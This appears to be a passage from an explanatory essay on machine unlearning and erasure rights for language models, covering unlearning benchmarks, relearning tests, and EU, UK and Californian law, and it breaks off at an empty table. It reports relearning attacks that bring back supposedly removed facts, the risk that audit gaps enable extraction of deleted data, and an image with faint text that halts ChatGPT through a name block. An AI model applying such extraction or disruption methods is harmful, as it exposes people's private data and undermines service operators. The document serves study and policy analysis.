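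Sceptics would say that the 45% shows how much about Ana remains in any useful model trained on other people's writing. Once the tester had compared the individual answers, they could accept the 47% as reasonable evidence that the developer had removed her records. They would then check which facts the finished product reveals and ask the developer to suppress the harmful ones, such as her asthma.

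The developer rarely has the 45% figure, because getting it means retraining the model, so it sees only a fall from 80% to 47%. If retraining would have left 20%, nearly half of the forgetting remains to be done. If it would have left 60%, the developer has also removed a good deal of what the model learned from other people's writing.

### Tests with invented people

Researchers can feasibly train the missing reference model if they invent the people. Maini and colleagues do this for TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning a model only on the authors to be kept.

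To compare it with the unlearned model, they calculate a "truth ratio" for each question about the forgotten authors:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

The ratio $R$ is the average probability a model assigns to the wrong answers divided by the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer, with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that retains the fact has a low $R$. For example, if the wrong answers average 0.02 and the correct one gets 0.2, $R$ is 0.1. The test uses a reworded answer because a model may have stopped producing the exact sentence it learned while still assigning a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones.

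The researchers then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two models' distributions of $R$. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned and the reference model have a ratio of at most $r$, the gap is

$$D = \max_r \left| F_u(r) - F_r(r) \right|$$

The unlearned model passes if a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Passing is easier with fewer questions, and two authors provide only 40. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies the test to everyone removed so far, not just the latest person, so it catches methods that let previously deleted information resurface.

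FAME, a newer benchmark by Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025, *FAME*), has 1,000 fictitious actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 facts about each person, including an address and a phone number. Researchers can try to remove a whole person or only some of the facts, as when Ana wants a model to forget her asthma but not her job. The range of languages matters because removing a fact in one language doesn't always remove it in another.

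The invented authors in TOFU and the actors in FAME don't appear in other people's data. If a developer removes an actor's profile and retrains the model, it can only guess about her, so removing her records is nearly the same as making her unrecoverable. If nobody else's data described Ana, her retrained model would score about 30% instead of 45%, and it would get the same verdict under the narrow and the demanding view. Invented people with stated relationships and ShadowBench's questions about celebrities come closer to her situation. A benchmark for Ana's case would also need relatives who write about each other, and two reference models, one trained with the relatives' texts and one without.

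### Relearning tests

A model that answers like the reference may still hold the removed facts in a form that a little training brings back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a way to check. After unlearning, the researchers trained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others. They gave the original model the same extra training and calculated

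$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after extra training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after extra training}}$$

The rate was above 88% for facts from the main stage of training. The extra training had not included the tested facts, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden those facts rather than removed them.

Other researchers train the model on part or all of the forget set. Any model can learn from this, so a fair standard is how quickly a reference model that never saw the data would learn it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a tenth of the forget set. The reference model still revealed little of the rest, and a model unlearned with one version of negative preference optimization gave similar results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the whole set. Models that had unlearned it through standard negative preference optimization,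 gradient ascent, or training to answer "I don't know" quickly recovered the facts. A newer method delayed recovery longer but fell short of retraining.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on three models, the methods that had seemed to work best before the extra training showed the most recovery after it. Recovery can also happen partly because the extra training repairs a damaged model. Gradient ascent had badly damaged one of these models, and the extra training raised its accuracy on general questions from 26% to 55%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review 187 works in *SoK* and conclude that researchers should judge forgetting by how easily a model relearns as well as by its current answers.

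In Ana's case, someone running a relearning test could mistake deduction for recovery. Suppose the developer has removed every trace of her home town and of her connection with Luka. A tester then trains the model on the fact that Luka is her brother, and it names the town. It may have deduced this from data about Luka's childhood, which, on the narrow view, the developer was entitled to keep. To tell the difference, the tester could give the same extra training to a model retrained without Ana's records. If that model also names the town, the answer is no evidence that her records survived. Relearning tests require changing the model's weights, which only the developer can do unless it has published them.

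### Evidence from the developer

The developer can make a comparison that Ana can't, because it has the model from before the deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring how much less probable the unlearned model finds an answer $y$ of $n$ words:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\big]$$

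A deletion counts as auditable if $G$ clearly separates the removed data from the retained data. The model should also forget the removed data, keep the rest, and give no unusual answers that would reveal to outsiders what it was asked to forget. On TOFU, none of 11 unlearning methods met all four conditions.

The solution has two parts. First, if the gap between the original and unlearned models is too small, the developer trains the unlearned model further, aiming for a gap of at least 6 on the removed answers. A gap of 6 means the original model gives each word about 400 times as much probability as the unlearned model does. Second, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts a reply, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. It then tries again with the rejected words blocked. With 20 authors to remove, this raised the average audit score from 0.944 to 0.997,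 where 1 is perfect separation.

However, the unchanged original model still writes the answers, and the unlearned model only helps to filter them. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, this is suppression, so a nearly perfect audit score doesn't show that the developer has removed Ana's records from the system she is worried about. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the gap to extract the data people had asked to delete.

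If Ana and Luka both wrote about the divorce, perfectly removing her posts might hardly change the probability of a correct answer, so a successful deletion would look like a failure. Overlap between removed and retained texts can also make the filter block too much. On a benchmark of news articles with such overlap, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

Ana would also have to trust the developer's figures. Maini and colleagues cite a result by Thudi and others that in some cases nobody can verify unlearning by examining the model, even with a complete record of how its weights changed during training. Xu and colleagues point out that a deleted fact may survive elsewhere in the product, such as in a search index, a cache or an assistant's stored memories, and that a later update can bring it back. If the developer's crawler collects Ana's posts again for the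 next model, the current model's test results won't show whether the new one has forgotten her, so somebody would have to repeat the tests on the whole product after every update.

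## What the right to erasure covers

Before a tester can build a reference model for Ana, someone has to decide which data her request covers. In the European Union, that depends mainly on whom the data is about, whereas in California it depends mainly on where the business got the data.

### Other people's words as one's own data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ..." regardless of who wrote it.

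The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the examining body for all the personal data it held about him. It withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner rejected his complaint. The court sided with Nowak. The examiner's comments on the script were linked to him in all three ways. They gave an opinion of his performance, the examiner wrote them to evaluate him, and they could affect his chances of entering the profession. They could also be the examiner's personal data.

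Luka's sentence about the divorce is therefore Ana's personal data as well as his own. EU law starts out close to the more demanding view of forgetting, because Ana can make a claim about information that describes her, no matter who wrote it.

A text about somebody else can also relate to Ana. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addresses information about relatives in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, such information counts as a person's own data if somebody is likely to use it to evaluate or influence that person, or if its use could realistically lead others to treat that person differently. The newspaper profile of Luka might therefore become Ana's personal data once a recruiter uses it to work out where she grew up. The CJEU had already moved partly in this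 direction in a Lithuanian case, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022). It held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner can amount to processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

Article 16 also lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, but whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. Nowak couldn't correct his wrong answers, because the exam existed to find out what he knew. He could have asked for a correction if the examiners had confused his script with another candidate's. If Luka writes that Ana was to blame for the divorce, his blog may be an accurate record of his opinion. Ana has a better case for correction if a model's output presents that opinion as fact or includes a second divorce that never happened.

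### When a person can demand erasure

Under Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), a company must erase personal data "concerning" a person without undue delay, but only if one of six grounds applies. Two of them don't apply to Ana: a legal duty to erase the data, and the collection of the data from a child through an online service. The other four are that the company no longer needs the data, that she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it, that she has successfully objected to the processing, or that the company processed the data unlawfully.

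Developers that scrape the web often rely on their "legitimate interest" in building a model rather than on consent, according to another consultation draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Ana then has no consent to withdraw, but she can object under Article 21 if she gives reasons connected with her own situation, such as the risk that a recruiter will reject her because of her asthma. The developer must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests.

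Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Ana's forum post about her asthma may qualify, if she clearly meant the general public to read it. Luka's mention of her asthma can't qualify, because she didn't publish it. The developer may therefore have a weaker legal basis for processing what Luka wrote about her health than what she wrote herself, which is the opposite of what the narrow view implies.

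The EDPB's draft on web scraping, however, suggests that a developer that collects some sensitive data incidentally, despite measures to avoid it, may be able to rely on *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), a CJEU ruling about search engines. The court applied the prohibition on processing such data to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to check a page when somebody asked, not before listing it.

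A company can also refuse to erase data it needs for certain purposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

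Freedom of expression mostly helps Luka. Data protection law can apply to his blog even though he is a private person. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), the CJEU applied the law to a Swedish parish worker whose home page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot. But if Ana asked Luka to take down his account of the divorce, he could invoke his right to tell his own story. It is less clear whether a developer can invoke the same freedom for a model trained on his blog. The developer could argue that its users have a right to receive information, but that argument is stronger for a senator's voting record than for a payroll clerk's divorce.

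Under Article 11, a developer that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to gather more information just to answer a request, though Ana can supply that information herself.

### Removing the link but not the page

The best-known ruling on the right to be forgotten, *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014), left the information online. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned links to them. The Spanish data protection authority refused to act against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but told Google to remove the links.

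The CJEU held that a search engine may have to remove links to pages about a person from the results for that person's name, even if the pages stay online and their publication is lawful. A search by name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life, which would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The court thought this affects the person separately from the original publication, and often more than the publication does. The person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the pages this way, but may not if, for example, the person has a role in public life.

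Under this ruling, a person can object to information that somebody else published, as the demanding view holds. But the remedy makes the information harder to find without removing it, which is what sceptics prefer.

A language model that answers "Who is Ana?" compiles a similar overview, so she has a good argument that the developer should at least stop it from mentioning her divorce. It is harder to say whether a filter would be enough. *Google Spain* was about a list of links, not what a model holds in its weights. Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it, so if the weights contain Ana's data, the developer is still processing it even with a filter in place.

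### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argues in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a model's weights don't contain personal data. A model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only numbers that reflect how such pieces relate to one another. In the authority's view, these fragments don't point to a particular person the way an IP address or an exam script does. It accepts that researchers have extracted training data from models, but says that such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal in Germany, so they may not count as a realistic way to identify anyone.

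On this view, Ana can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the developer must respect her rights while training the model. But she has no rights over the finished model, and a company can lawfully use it even if the developer trained it unlawfully. In 2023 the Danish authority similarly compared a model to a statistical report.

The argument about fragments isn't convincing on its own. A hard disk also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which is about anyone, so the test should be whether the machine can put the name and the fact back together. Hamburg replies to a similar point about encryption that a key restores an encrypted text exactly, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. This is true, but Ana's case only requires that a sentence about her can be recovered. The argument about effort also fits poorly with the results of Staufer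 and Morehouse, who obtained celebrities' dates of birth without access to the weights.

Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), takes a different position from Hamburg, stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

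The EDPB rejected a general answer in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so national authorities have to judge each model separately. A model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data is never anonymous. One example is a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, given all the means that someone might reasonably use:

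- somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities may expect more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only a company's employees can use. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, the authority can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

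Both risks have to be insignificant for everybody in the training data. A model that reliably gives celebrities' birthdays therefore fails, even if it has learned nothing about Ana. So the failure doesn't prove that the model contains her data, and deciding her request still requires finding out what it can reveal about her.

The test resembles the demanding view because it depends on what people can recover from a model, not on who supplied the data. But it determines whether the GDPR applies to the model, and doesn't oblige a developer to make the model anonymous whenever someone asks to be forgotten. The EDPB thinks that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't make later use unlawful. Cohen, Smith and colleagues, by contrast, thought that differential privacy shouldn't save a model trained on data collected without proper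 consent.

The opinion is less clear about what Ana can insist on when a model isn't anonymous. It lists voluntary safeguards, such as letting people report personal data that a model has memorized so that the developer can try unlearning, or using techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, but the EDPB mentions them together and doesn't say when suppression would be enough. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes a similar gap in the draft on web scraping, which acknowledges that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something but doesn't always adjust its requirements to reflect this.

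### Personal for one company but not another

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the CJEU held that such data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the commenters. The board still had to inform the commenters of any recipients, because that duty depended on what the board itself knew when it collected the comments.

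*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) describes a relative approach to data protection, in which the same data can be personal for one party but not for another. A company that downloads a language model but has never seen the training data might argue on this basis that the model contains no personal data from its own perspective, even if it does from the developer's.

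This argument is weak if the model links Ana's divorce to her full name, because anyone can identify her from that. It is stronger if the model has learned only that a forum user called "trailmouse" has asthma. But the ways a company could identify someone include getting help from others, and the EDPB warns in its draft on anonymisation that AI agents are making identification faster and cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' test on Hacker News users supports this. A pseudonymous post that the law treats as anonymous may therefore become personal data a year later.

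The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data to reflect this ruling. The National Law Review reports "marked unease" about the plan among EU data protection bodies.

### What counts as an inference from her data

The draft on anonymisation also addresses the sceptics' point that useful data always allows guesses about people. Someone might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement isn't. Similarly, a bank might learn from past loans that people with certain traits often fail to repay, and then predict that a new applicant will default. The prediction concerns the applicant, but the records of past loans don't.

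The EDPB proposes a comparison to separate such guesses from inferences that depend on a person's own data. Let $D$ be the original data, $D'$ the same data with everything relating to that person removed, and $A$ the procedure that turns data into what the company publishes or uses. If people can infer a fact about her equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$, the inference rests on general knowledge. If they can infer it only from $A(D)$, it depends on her data, and the company can't treat $A(D)$ as unrelated to her.

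If $A$ is the training of a language model, $A(D')$ is a retrained model, as in the retraining standard. But the EDPB's $D'$ excludes everything *relating to* the person, whereas the narrow view excludes only what she supplied. For Ana, the EDPB's $D'$ would lack Luka's account of the divorce and the staff page as well as her own posts. A model trained on it could still guess that she is a woman, but it couldn't report her divorce.

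The test also gives a plausible answer about her home town. The model can learn only from Luka's blog that Ana is his sister. That fact relates to her, so it is missing from $D'$, and the retrained model can't connect her with the mill town. The inference depends on her data, even if the newspaper profile of Luka isn't about her. If a colleague who already knows that they are siblings asks where Luka grew up, the retrained model can also answer, so the answer wouldn't count against the developer. The test is less demanding than a requirement to protect Ana from everyone, whatever they already know.

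The EDPB designed this comparison to test whether data is anonymous, not to decide what a developer must do about an erasure request. Developers rarely retrain large models, so it helps that the draft also allows other evidence, such as tracing how someone reached the inference.

### California's narrower right

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask a business to delete personal information "about the consumer which the business has collected from the consumer". The legislature chose this wording in 2018, and a ballot measure that revised the Act in 2020 kept it. A separate right to know covers information a business has collected *about* a person from any source. Someone can therefore learn that a company has obtained information about her from others but be unable to have it deleted under this rule.

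This is the closest either system comes to the narrow view, but it may not cover even Ana's own posts. As with the formal definitions of deletion, it is unclear whether a developer collects a post "from" its author when a crawler copies it from a forum. More importantly, the Act doesn't count publicly available information as personal information. Publicly available information includes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, which probably covers posts on an open forum.

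Ana has even less power to delete what Luka wrote. Information also counts as public if it was released by someone the person told, unless she had restricted it to a specific audience. If Ana told Luka about her asthma without any such restriction, his blog may have made it public in the legal sense. Deletion requests also don't cover information that "belongs to" another person, and a business can refuse a request in order to protect free speech. A person can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, but this right also excludes public information.

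California treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself, including from public sources. But the right to deletion covers information collected "from" a person, and a business that infers something about Ana hasn't obviously collected it from her. On the plain wording, she may be able to see the inference but not have it deleted.

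California's legislature has been clearer than European authorities about the status of models. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, adds AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the Act's list of formats in which personal information can exist, alongside compressed and encrypted files. A Californian developer therefore can't simply adopt Hamburg's argument that a model stores only abstract numbers. But the law concerns the form of the information, not its source, so a model can contain personal information about Ana that she has no right to have deleted.

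The Delete Act of 2023 has a broader rule for data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to check for requests at least every 45 days and delete the personal information, including inferences, that they hold about the people who sent them. They must also keep deleting any they acquire later.

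This duty is closer to the demanding view because it doesn't depend on who supplied the information. But it excludes public information, and it covers an AI developer that trains on data about strangers only if the developer also sells their personal information. Someone could argue that selling access to a model that outputs such information counts as selling it. AB 1008 makes that argument easier, but it would still extend the law beyond the conventional data brokers it was written for.

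### Ana's four facts

The table shows how the two systems would probably treat each fact Ana's model can give about her, assuming she lives where the law applies and the developer is large enough to be covered.

| Fact and route | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, from her own forum post | Her personal data; she can object and seek erasure | Probably exempt because the post was public |
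| Divorce, from Luka's blog | Her personal data, but freedom of expression may limit erasure | Probably outside the deletion right |
| Home town, deduced through Luka | Probably her personal data if the model supplies the link | Perhaps personal information, but probably not collected "from" her |
| Being a woman, guessed from her name | The answer is her data; the general pattern isn't | Perhaps personal information if used in a profile, but probably not collected "from" her |

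In the EU, the first three rows leave open what the developer has to do to the model. If Hamburg is right, the developer has to deal with the training data and the answers but can leave the weights alone. If the weights contain Ana's data, the right to erasure can apply to them too, but neither the GDPR nor the EDPB specifies how completely a method has to remove a fact, or what happens if removing it also damages true information about Luka.

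The developer could delete a saved conversation in which the model guessed that Ana is a woman, but the model can make the same guess again. No record of Ana produced the guess, so blocking the answer is the only way to stop it without damaging what the model has learned about names. If the guess is wrong, her right to correction helps her more than her right to erasure, though the developer may then have to store her actual sex to keep the system from repeating the error.

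## What regulators have required of AI developers

The GDPR doesn't specify how thoroughly a model has to forget someone, so regulators have had to work this out with developers. So far they have mostly asked developers to explain what they do with people's data, let people object, and filter training text and the model's answers. No European authority appears to have ordered a developer to remove a particular person from the weights of a trained language model.

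### Agreements before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Much of its work on AI is voluntary and happens before a product launches. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a way to influence a product's design before the company processes anyone's data. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025. The DPC's observations on AI have separate chapters on the right to object and on collecting no more data than necessary, but none on erasure.

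In 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the DPC asked it to. Meta went ahead in May 2025, and the DPC reported that the company had made its objection form easier to use and added filters for training data and outputs. However, Meta had warned in its 2024 notice that it might still process information about people who objected, or who had no account, if somebody else posted a photo of them or mentioned them in a caption. If Ana objected, her own posts would stay out of the training data, but Luka's posts about her might not.

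In 2024 the DPC also began High Court proceedings against X, which then agreed to suspend its use of personal data to train its chatbot Grok, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. The DPC's announcement of the agreement did not mention removing anything Grok might already have learned.

The most recent commitments concern private messages. AI agents can now read a user's email to act on it, which also exposes everyone who writes to that user. In a statement of 4 December, the DPC (2026) revealed that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but have now promised not to. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it breaks the GDPR. Several companies also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records, though talks on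 that continue.

The ban on training protects Ana better than any opt-out could, because it doesn't depend on her objecting. If she emailed Luka about her asthma and he connected an agent to his account, she would probably never know that the agent had read her message, so she couldn't object. The ban also puts into practice part of what Brown and colleagues proposed, though it doesn't cover Luka's blog.

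### Whether a filter is enough

In 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office asked developers and others how generative AI should accommodate people's rights over their data. Developers mainly answered that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or impossible, and that output filters should handle erasure and correction. Civil society groups replied that users can easily get around filters. They argued that developers who couldn't respect people's rights should have to retrain their models on lawfully collected data.

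The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* partly supports the critics, concluding that filters may not be sufficient because they "do not actually remove the data from the model." Developers need a way to act on requests about the training data, and about the trained model if the model contains personal data. The ICO had received no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures for doing this, and warned that developers without effective tools might be processing data unlawfully.

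The changes the ICO announced in October 2026 are more modest. Stan (2026) explains in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had selected 11 developers based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation of Grok.

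Most of the commitments concern clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple will document its safety measures and the filters that exclude some data from training. Such filters might keep Ana's phone number out of a future model, but neither commitment lets her have it removed from the current one.

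The ICO admits that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with UK law, and has raised the problem with the government. It counts removing someone's details from a trained model among the unsolved problems (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). In the meantime, developers have to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). A developer could meet that standard with a good filter, even though the ICO thought in 2024 that filters might not be enough.

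Many organizations have trouble erasing people even from ordinary databases. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes a coordinated review in which 32 authorities gathered answers from 764 organizations (Reed Smith, *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, 2026). The problems included missing procedures, ineffective anonymization and data left in backups (MLex, *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs*, 2026). Some organizations also found it hard to weigh erasure against other people's rights (TechGDPR, *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026*, 2026). Nine authorities started or continued formal investigations (Matheson, *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*).

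The review covered organizations of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about AI developers. But a developer could easily make the same mistakes. If it deletes Ana's posts from its current training data but forgets an archived copy, the posts may end up in the next model.

### Blocking a name instead of correcting a fact

Complaints about false statements have been harder for developers to handle, because the person usually wants the statement corrected rather than blocked. The ICO notes that a developer can sometimes refuse to erase data because its legitimate interests outweigh the person's, but can't refuse to correct data on that ground if the person has evidence that the data is wrong.

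Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to impose such requirements. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to let anyone, including non-users, have false statements about them corrected, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to give non-users an easy way to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI restored the service in late April with procedures for erasure and objection, but told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct errors.

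In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT before identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough about the training, had not reported a data breach to it and had no age checks. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign, partly to tell users and non-users how to object to training. Because OpenAI had by then opened a European headquarters in Dublin, the Garante sent its files to the DPC to pursue any continuing violations. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case didn't settle whether a developer may block an answer instead of correcting or erasing a fact, because the fine wasn't for failing to do either.

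In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block everything else about him too. The authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in March 2025.

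By then noyb had a more serious case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. All of this was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In a complaint to Norway's data protection authority, noyb argued that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't excuse such an answer. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop similar errors.

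ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story because it had begun to search the web for information about people, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model. Searching helps people like Holmen because the web contains the truth about them, but it would make things worse for Ana, who objects to true information that a search would find on Luka's blog.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery that he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal. Blocking their names stopped the false statements but also prevented ChatGPT from summarizing Turley's articles or discussing Hood's work as mayor. ChatGPT also refused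 to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake.

Such a block also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the system. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image with "David Mayer" written in faint type could end a conversation. If a developer blocked Ana's full name in the same way, anyone could add it to a web page to stop the chatbot from summarizing the page.

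### People in other people's address books

The main European precedent on non-users involves WhatsApp and came before ChatGPT. WhatsApp lets users upload their phone's contact list to find out who else has an account, and the list includes the numbers of people who don't. WhatsApp turned each of those numbers into a shorter code, deleted the number and stored the code with a list of the users who had uploaded the number. If the person joined later, WhatsApp could quickly show them to those users.

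WhatsApp argued that the codes were anonymous because several phone numbers could produce the same one. The DPC was ready to accept this, but other national authorities objected and the dispute went to the EDPB, which decided in July 2021 that the codes were still personal data when WhatsApp stored them alongside its users' numbers. Someone with access to the system could run a non-user's number through the same procedure and see which users were linked to the result, and a list of people who know Ana can identify her even if her own number is gone.

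The DPC then fined WhatsApp €225 million for not telling people enough about what it did with their data, including €75 million for failing to inform non-users. It required WhatsApp to explain publicly how it collected non-users' details from users' contact lists, but did not order it to stop or to ask non-users for permission.

WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision at the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in 2022, ruling that the company could challenge only the DPC's final decision. In February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back to the General Court to consider WhatsApp's arguments against the EDPB's decision, including those on whether the codes were personal data.

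AI developers have a similar dispute with regulators about notice. They told the ICO that informing every person whose data they scrape would take disproportionate effort, and that a public notice should be enough. Anthropic's policy for non-users follows this approach. A public notice takes little effort and is probably unavoidable, because a developer can't write to everyone a blog mentions. But Ana would think to read the policy only if she already knew that the developer might hold data about her.

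### The pending change to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill to settle some of these questions. The bill, part of the Commission's "digital omnibus" package, would amend the GDPR, but the European Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted it. A separate bill from the same package amended the EU's AI Act and has been in force since July 2026, but it does not change the right to erasure.

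The proposed GDPR changes would confirm that developers can rely on their legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, unless people's rights outweigh those interests. In return, people would have an unconditional right to object, so Ana would no longer have to explain why her situation justifies an objection. The right covers personal data about her, whoever wrote it, so she might be able to use it against Luka's account of the divorce as well as her own posts. Defenders of the narrow view would dislike that, because it would nearly let her veto her brother's contribution.

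The bill would also create an exception for small amounts of sensitive data that developers collect despite trying to avoid it. If they found such data in a training set or a model, they would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the system from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others. In that case, a developer could lawfully suppress Luka's mention of Ana's asthma instead of removing it.

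The EDPB's draft guidance on web scraping already leaves some room for this, but only case by case. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the four conditions: the processing resembles a search engine's, the developer did not mean to collect sensitive data, it could not easily have foreseen doing so, and it takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

The Commission argues that developers need one clear rule across the EU instead of separate judgments by national authorities, and that the bill keeps the main safeguards. The DPC (2026) also said in its annual report for 2025 that innovation and regulation can and must coexist. Critics think the bill gives developers too much. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game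 for AI corporations to use". Noyb also argues that a right to object does little for people who don't know which companies have their data. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the rule on legitimate interests unnecessary because the law already allows developers to rely on such interests in suitable cases. They supported a limited exception for sensitive data but wanted its wording tightened.

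Schrems's warning probably overstates how much training practice would change, since many developers already rely on legitimate interests. His group's point about objections is stronger, because Ana can't object to a developer she has never heard of, and an unconditional right to object would help only people who managed to use it. The exception for sensitive data may matter more to her, because its effect would depend largely on what counts as disproportionate effort. If retraining always counts, developers will seldom have to remove anything from a finished model.

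### Four possible duties

A regulator that received Ana's complaint could require the developer to delete her own records before the next training run, suppress certain answers, keep the amount of information about her that tests can recover from the model below a set level, or restrict how people use the model's answers. The table compares these duties.

| Duty | Cost | Checking compliance | Effect on other people's speech |
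|---|---|---|---|
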